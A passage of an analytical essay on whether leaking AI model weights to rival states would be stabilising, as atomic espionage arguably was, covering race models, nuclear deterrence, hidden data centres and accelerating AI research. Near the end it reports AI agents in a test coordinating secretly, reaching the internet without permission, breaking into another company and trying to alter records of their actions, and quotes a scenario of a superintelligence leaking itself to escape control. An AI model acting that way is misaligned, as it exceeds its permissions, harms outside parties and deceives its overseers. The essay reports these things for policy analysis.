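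Toner still wants better security, because a company that gives up on stopping China may also let in North Korea, a terrorist group or a disaffected young person. This is a serious problem for anyone who welcomes leaks, since a government can't ensure that its weights reach one cautious rival and nobody else.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also count Toner among those who think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived, citing an interview she gave to the New York Times in August 2026. Neither her argument in the earlier interview nor Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument about theft uses the atomic spies as evidence. Both arguments share the structure of Hall's reasoning, but whether they are correct depends on how AI works, not on what Fuchs and Hall did.

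### Why a shorter lead could cause an accident

Assadi starts from the atomic spies and concludes in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* that AI espionage would probably increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The conclusion relies on a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In the model's simplest form, two teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it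 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. This is worth doing if:

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety down to Δ/e, unless its lead is so big that it can afford full safety. So:

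risk of disaster = 1 − Δ/e, or zero if Δ is at least e

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.1, the risk rises to 80 per cent. If the leader discovers the theft and the quarrel raises enmity on both sides to 0.8, the risk reaches 88 per cent. The direction of these changes matters, but the figures are much too high to be forecasts, because the model assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

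Knowing about the other team also makes the race more dangerous on average. Suppose that each capability could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are known, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, which averages a third, and the average risk is 67 per cent. The risk is higher because more leaders learn that their lead is too small to let them be careful than learn that it is large enough.

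Assadi points out that spying makes all three worse, since it shortens leads, raises enmity and tells each side what the other is doing. A reader's comment on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* disputes that this knowledge makes things worse. The reader argues that without spies a developer can't tell whether it is ahead, so it ought to assume that its rivals are level and put as little into safety as it can. In the model, an uninformed team weighs all the possibilities and takes moderate precautions. That is the model's least convincing result, because a frightened government might well behave as the reader expects.

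The model also leaves out the laggard's desperation. When capabilities are known, the weaker team never wins, so its recklessness does no harm. Assadi contrasts this with later work by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, in which a close race can be safer than a very uneven one. Cutting corners may be the only chance for a laggard that is far behind and hates the leader, whereas one that is nearly level can hope to win without taking extreme risks.

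An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the leader is always careful. A careful laggard's AI is always safe, but a reckless laggard's AI causes a disaster half the time.

| Laggard's position | Chance of winning if careful | Chance of winning if reckless | Value of being careful | Value of being reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind, enmity 1 | 2% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
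| Nearly level, enmity 1 | 45% | 60% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Far behind, enmity 0.5 | 2% | 20% | 0.51 | 0.50 |

A laggard that is far behind acts recklessly, which carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. It becomes careful if a theft brings it nearly level. But lower enmity also makes it careful, even when it is far behind, because it can then accept a safe victory for its rival.

In both works, enmity increases the danger, and Assadi expects the added danger to outweigh any benefit from a closer race. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends on the victim discovering the leak. Fuchs gave Moscow the bomb design in 1945, and the quarrel over him did not begin until 1950. A leak that stays secret can narrow the gap for years before it creates any hostility.

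Efforts to stop spies can backfire too. Assadi cites Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer whom the United States deported during the Cold War on unproven suspicions of spying. He later built missiles for China. Background checks at AI developers could similarly drive researchers to less careful competitors.

Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center and a member of OpenAI's board, is more worried about a leak while AI is rapidly improving itself. He thinks AI may soon do this so fast that its developers lose control of it unless they slow down. In a November 2026 interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continued as it was going. He thinks developers should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal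 the AI while it is improving itself, and the developers could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

Christiano agrees with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that theft would make a lead brief, but they consider different moments. Before anyone has built the most powerful AI, a government that expects theft has less reason to rush to build it. Once a developer has built it, a developer that expects theft has more to lose from each month of caution. The expectation of theft could therefore discourage a race from starting but make a race already under way more reckless.

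### Does a secure lead invite an attack?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite Russell's stance in the 1940s as a warning that a coming AI monopoly would invite preventive action. Their own proposal, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, is closer to deterrence. Each power would have little reason to bid for superintelligence because it would know that its rivals would disable the project, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by striking datacentres if necessary.

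Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but could become unstable. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, so developers might eventually manage without large datacentres that a rival could find and attack. Deterrence also works only if every government believes in it. And if developers become very good at keeping intruders out, they would prevent quiet sabotage as well as theft, and missiles may be the only way left to stop them. Better security might therefore not reduce the danger.

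Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the same problem as a dilemma for the United States. Rivals may keep pace with an American superintelligence project if they can spy on it, and may attack it if they can't. Katzke and Futerman mention the Manhattan Project's leaks to the Soviet Union only to show that perfect security is impossible. They add that extreme security would probably concentrate the work in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

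They think a state could race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war in only three situations. Its rivals might not realise how much superintelligence matters, but then the state would have little reason to race against them. It might hide its progress, but a project that size would be hard to conceal, given its energy use, supply chains and staff. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but that would require a race so close that it left no time for safety. Leaks could create this last situation, which would lower the risk of war but raise the risk of an accident.

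Katzke and Futerman argue that a losing state might attack, citing a war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A game can show that players find such an attack plausible, but they don't have to face the consequences. During the American nuclear monopoly, the leading state considered a preventive war, while Stalin concentrated on catching up.

Katzke and Futerman don't think a race is inevitable. In place of the prisoner's dilemma, they describe a trust dilemma, in which a state prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with nothing. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when:

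10 × q > 2 × q + 1 × (1 − q)

This is true whenever q is above one in nine. The threshold is low because the reward for mutual restraint is set high, which supporters of racing would dispute. Spying could help here, since an agent who confirms that the rival has no secret project raises q and makes restraint easier. In Armstrong's model, however, knowledge of the rival adds to the danger. Copying the weights may therefore have the opposite effect from only reporting on the project.

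Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that fear of losing an AI race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy a rival's whole programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking a nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. They cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack for this last point.

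But Rendall and colleagues don't rule out such a war. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war neither side had planned.

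A losing state would attack only if several conditions held at once. The table shows what these arguments imply about each condition and how likely theft is to affect it.

| What the losing state must believe | How plausible it is | Effect of likely theft |
|---|---|---|
| The leader will soon gain a decisive advantage | Doubtful now, more plausible if AI starts improving itself quickly | Weakens it, since a copy may restore the balance |
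| It can see the advantage coming in time | Fairly plausible for a huge project, though AI capability is hard to measure | Strengthens it, since spies also report progress |
| An attack would stop the leader for long | Doubtful, because the work can move or resume | Little effect |
| It could survive the retaliation | Very doubtful between nuclear powers | Little effect |
| It has no better option | Plausible if security is very good | Weakens it, since stealing is safer than bombing |

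Theft mostly makes an attack less likely, because a state that can copy the leader's model has little reason to start a war over it. This is the strongest point for Hall's side, but it applies only while the copy helps. If the leader can pull ahead again within weeks, or if the losing state has too few chips to benefit from the copy, the losing state's fear will return.

Rendall and colleagues also point out that two states may each overestimate their strength because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. A hidden theft could add to this confusion, because the leading state would think it was well ahead when it wasn't and might press its rival harder than it otherwise would.

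### A lead cut from 24 months to 6

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a leading state is about to build a much more powerful AI. Its rival would normally need 24 months to catch up, but both sides expect the lead to last only 6 months because the rival will probably steal the weights. The outcome depends on how long the leader needs to turn the AI into lasting dominance.

| Time the leader needs | Chance this is true | With a 24-month lead | With a 6-month lead |
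|---|---|---|---|
| More than 24 months, even in a hurry | 30% | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| 18 months with care, 12 in a hurry | 50% | The leader dominates without hurrying | Nobody dominates |
| 18 months with care, 5 in a hurry | 20% | The leader dominates without hurrying | The leader dominates only if it hurries |

A rival that is 24 months behind faces a 70 per cent chance of being dominated. If theft cuts the gap to 6 months, that chance falls to 20 per cent, and the rival is much less afraid. If the chance that the rival starts a war is a fifth of its chance of being dominated, the theft reduces the risk of war from 14 per cent to 4 per cent.

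The leader's position changes in the opposite way. It never has to hurry with 24 months, but with 6 it must hurry or give up. Suppose it hurries only when 5 months would be enough, and hurrying brings a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The added risk is then 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. The leak therefore makes the rivalry safer, lowering the total risk from 14 per cent to about 10.

Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that 5 hurried months would be enough, and a 20 per cent chance that the leader needs at least 12 months. The rival's chance of being dominated falls only from 70 per cent to 50, so the risk of war falls from 14 per cent to 10. But the risk of disaster from hurrying rises to 15 per cent. The total risk is about 25 per cent, so the leak makes the rivalry more dangerous. The two effects balance when hurrying has a 28 per cent chance of working.

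So the net effect depends mostly on whether a short lead is still worth rushing to exploit, and what the leader believes about this matters more than the truth. With the original chances, if the leader wrongly thinks 5 months would be enough in the cases where it really needs 12, it hurries in 70 per cent of cases instead of 20. The risk of disaster is then 21 per cent, which eliminates the benefit of a calmer rival.

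Truman did not know how much spies were shortening the American lead, so the atomic theft gave him little reason to hurry. American AI developers already expect China to try to steal their models, so they could feel pressure to hurry even before any theft.

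## Where does the analogy fail?

The analogy is weakest on what a monopoly would let the leading state do. Before August 1949, the Soviet Union could not respond to an American atomic attack with atomic weapons of its own. China and the United States can already destroy each other's cities, so an American lead in AI threatens China less than the bomb threatened Stalin, unless AI could somehow disarm China. Most of the other differences make a leak less stabilizing than the Soviet bomb was. A thief can run a stolen model in secret, would find it a poor deterrent, and might pass it on to people nobody can deter.

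### Both sides can already retaliate

Theodore Hall's best argument was that once a second country had nuclear weapons, the first could no longer attack without fear of retaliation. China already has nuclear weapons, so it doesn't need a leaked AI model for that. The political scientist James Fearon argues that no AI, from today's models to superintelligence, will change this. His argument is a chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

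Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares a conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Even if AI made the United States far richer and its army far better, the United States could not safely force China to give up anything vital.

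AI could change this if it let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched. The attacker would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, and could never rehearse the whole operation. A cyberattack on the rival's command systems might prevent some launches, but the rival can cut those systems off from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes.

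A near-perfect missile defence would also defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. Fearon thinks the rival could get round it by using decoys, using missiles that change course at random, or smuggling bombs into the country. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview, adds that a first strike that is 95 per cent effective is still not good enough. A rival with 500 warheads would have 25 left.

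Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disagrees, largely about cost. The United States has only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, so they would stop about 24 warheads on average. In a longer article, Pimpale argues that AI could cut production costs enough for a superpower to afford thousands more interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. Russia and China also keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where a surprise attack could catch them.

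This is a better reply to Fearon than supposing that a superintelligence could do anything. But a state would need time to put 100,000 interceptors into orbit, and its rivals would see them going up and could send their launchers out of garrison. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that these countermeasures only buy time, because a state without comparable AI could not keep improving its forces fast enough. If that is right, a leak could help the weaker state preserve its second-strike capability, and so be stabilising in a way that Fearon's argument does not allow for.

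Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon discounts superintelligence partly because nobody can define it. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine but still did harm. This is fair, but Fearon's main points are about missing information and the impossibility of testing, which would hamper even a very intelligent attacker. He is probably right about the next several years, but it is much harder to be confident about a world in which AI has been transforming industry for a decade.

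The atomic precedent loses much of its relevance if no one can gain a decisive monopoly on AI. Hall and Judge Kaufman disagreed about whether ending the American nuclear monopoly was good, but both thought it mattered a great deal. If nobody could dominate with AI anyway, a leaked model would mostly change who earns money from AI and who has better hackers.

Governments might still act on a false belief that the first mover would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that this expectation is driving a dangerous race. For example, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the winner's monopoly as nearly infinite and the loser's position as fatal, and concludes that nuclear deterrence no longer helps. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in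 ASI Deterrence*, thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, but still sees a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had one.

There is little sign of such fear so far. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr also expects AI to improve so unevenly across fields that no single moment would give one country a complete advantage.

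### A stolen model is a vague threat

Even a few atomic bombs can threaten a capital city. The threat from a stolen AI model is less definite, because the damage it could do depends on the thief's chips and the victim's defences. It is also hard to demonstrate, because a state that shows it can break into a power grid also shows the grid's owners what to repair.

Biological weapons are the closest parallel to the bomb. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, distribute and administer a vaccine. Even so, a virus could spread back to the attacker's own population, which Fearon thinks is one reason states have rarely used such weapons.

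Fearon describes one way AI hacking might discourage war. If both sides can break into each other's military systems, neither can be sure its own will work, so both may hesitate to start a complicated operation. This effect would be mild compared with the fear of losing a city. A copied model would therefore give China much less protection than the first Soviet bomb gave Stalin, so AI leakage is less stabilising than atomic espionage was.

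### The leader may not know its lead has gone

Washington learned of the Soviet test within three weeks, from radioactive debris caught in air filters. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, expects no equivalent way to detect superintelligence. Neither side may be able to tell when the other has reached it, and people may take a long time to agree that it exists.

Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't show which model is running inside. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume as Fearon, doubts that outward signs could even distinguish civilian from military computing. China could therefore run a stolen model at a known site.

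It could also use a hidden data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre has to be before outsiders can no longer find it. The paper cites a test in which an automated search of satellite images found every site that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed every smaller one. Large sites need distinctive cooling equipment, but a site with 1,000 chips can use the same coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could hide a site with as many as 100,000 chips.

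*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train a large model in an underwater data centre, but that maintenance would be so difficult that only a state determined to hide would try. Disguising the data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be much easier.

A weapon can deter only people who know about it. Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test, so Stalin did not have to reveal the bomb himself. A state with stolen weights would have to reveal the theft itself, and the developer would then look for the spy or security flaw and cut off access to the next model. The thief will usually do better by keeping quiet, so the leader will keep acting as if it were still well ahead.

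The leader could also wrongly believe that a theft had happened. Either way, a hidden leak is less stabilising than the Soviet bomb. Its one advantage is that it would not provoke an alarmed reaction like Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb, at least until someone discovered it. Distillation is easier to notice, since developers can see the accounts and the questions they submit.

### A few months could matter more than four years

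A stolen AI model might help whoever takes it do research, which a stolen bomb design could not. Anthropic estimates that AI completed about 1 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in early 2026, and 26 per cent that August. If AI takes over the rest, each model could help build a better one faster than people could.

Chan and colleagues say that whether progress then speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, or r. Better AI adds to the supply of automated researchers, but good ideas also become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the added researchers more than offset this difficulty, and slows if r is below 1. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and without other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half.

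Suppose the pace grows at a steady exponential rate over that time. Measured in years of progress at today's speed, the total after t years is about:

0.65 × (10^(t/1.5) − 1)

A rival that follows the same path six months behind starts with a deficit of about half a year's progress. When the leader reaches a year and a half, the deficit is:

0.65 × (10 − 4.64) ≈ 3.5 years

A six-month lead would then represent almost as much progress as developers now make in four years, the length of the atomic monopoly. Theft would be very tempting, because copying the leader's model would erase the deficit at once. But a month-old copy would already be more than ten months behind, measured at today's pace. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a thief who wants to reach the front has to take models that developers are still using internally, because waiting for the public release would set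 the thief back months.

The thief could also use the copy for its own research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of such researchers. A thief with 7 per cent as many chips could support 70,000 for every million the leader could. That is far more than the thousands of people any AI company now employs, but the leader would still probably pull ahead again.

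This may be too dramatic. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and if those experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, AI software probably cannot set off such an acceleration by itself. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. The effect of speed is unclear because it makes a monopoly more frightening and a theft more valuable, but could also erase the theft's benefit within weeks.

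### Stolen weights can spread further

Stalin could have given the Nagasaki design to every government in the world without creating another nuclear power that year, because each would still have needed plutonium. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which requires rare materials, with AI models, which spread easily once their weights leak. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the modified model widely.

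Even someone who agrees with Fearon should worry about this. He doubts that AI will let one great power dominate another, but he thinks it could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or even radiological weapons. Deterrence works poorly against people who have no territory to lose or who want to die. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

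A government that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it to itself. It would want the advantage, and it would have as much to fear from terrorists as the victim did. But it might have no better security than the developer it stole from. Companies that distil a model have different incentives, since some, including DeepSeek, publish their own models' weights to attract users.

As with the atomic spies, the effect of a leak depends partly on how much it speeds up the spread. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models were only four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a leak gives criminals a dangerous capability a few months early, while others would still have been preparing defences. This does less harm than a permanent spread, but it still makes leakage less stabilising.

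### The model itself may be the danger

A stolen bomb design posed no danger until people built a bomb and decided to use it, but a stolen AI system might do things that neither its developer nor its thief wants. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to complete separate tests of their hacking skills. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

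This happened at the company that built the agents, whereas a thief would know less about a model's faults and might not have the developer's monitoring tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says stolen weights could pose the same risks as openly released ones, but without any of the precautions. It also says thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to be careful.

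Each additional operator also adds another chance of an accident. If every operator of a very powerful AI has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.95^n

If each operator had an independent 5 per cent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident would be about 10 per cent with two operators and 23 per cent with five. These figures are invented, and the accidents might not be independent, since copies of one model would share its faults.

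A model could even leak itself. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion that a superintelligence trying to escape its developer's control might send its own code to foreign governments, with instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. In that case, a government that accepted the offer would be giving power to the system rather than gaining it.

On the other hand, the shared danger of losing control of superintelligence gives the two governments a reason to cooperate that Truman and Stalin lacked. Rendall and colleagues suggest joint safety research, so that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it. Neither country has to steal or surrender a model to do this research. The danger is therefore mostly an argument against leaking weights, though it is a good argument for deliberately sharing safety methods.

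### Companies sell access to AI

The US government owned the bomb, and only Truman could order its use, whereas private companies own the leading American AI models and sell access to them. According to Ferguson (2026), a historian, there are two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

A rival can therefore get some of the benefits of a leading model, and use it to cause harm, without stealing it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how a state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's coding agent into running an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. But the producing state can take access away, so a country that depends on it may want its own copy even when the price of access is low.

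Private ownership also makes it less certain that an American lead would become a weapon. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House volume, notes that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control AI that a private company had built. He thinks they might be content to let the Americans develop it first, then steal the results and use them better. An attack would then be counterproductive, because it would destroy the research they hoped to copy. Stalin had no comparable reason to want the Manhattan Project to succeed.

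The overall effect of private ownership is unclear. Sales can make a monopoly less frightening, but they also give a rival the access it needs for distillation.

### What survives

The table gives the direction in which each difference pushes the conclusion.

| Difference | The atomic case | AI | Effect on the case for leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear background | The Soviet Union had no bomb before 1949 | Both rivals can retaliate | Less stabilising, because there is less danger to remove |
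| Deterrence | A few bombs threaten cities | A model threatens nothing definite | Less stabilising |
| Visibility | A test leaves debris | A thief can run a model in secret | Less stabilising |
| Speed | A stolen design stays useful for decades | A copy can speed up research but may soon fall behind | Unclear |
| Onward spread | Every new owner needs fissile material | Anyone with the file and enough chips can run it | Less stabilising |
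| Loss of control | A bomb has no aims | A model may act against its owner's wishes | Less stabilising |
| Ownership | A state secret | Companies sell access | Unclear |

The analogy fails on Hall's claim that a copy would protect the weaker state. Stolen weights would make a rival harder to dominate only if AI could threaten the rival's nuclear forces, and if the rival had enough chips to respond and could keep up with later models. The Soviet bomb could become a deterrent without such conditions, though Stalin had to wait for an arsenal.

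*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers use the comparison, argues that one technology can provide warnings about another without closely resembling it. By that standard, several parts of the atomic case are still useful. A leak has to be judged by how much sooner the rival gets something it would probably have built anyway. Intelligence agencies can misjudge a rival badly, as the CIA did in 1949, and with AI they will have less physical evidence to correct them. A large technical lead can be hard to turn into political concessions, as Truman found. The discovery of a theft can also damage relations years after the rival has gained all it will from it.
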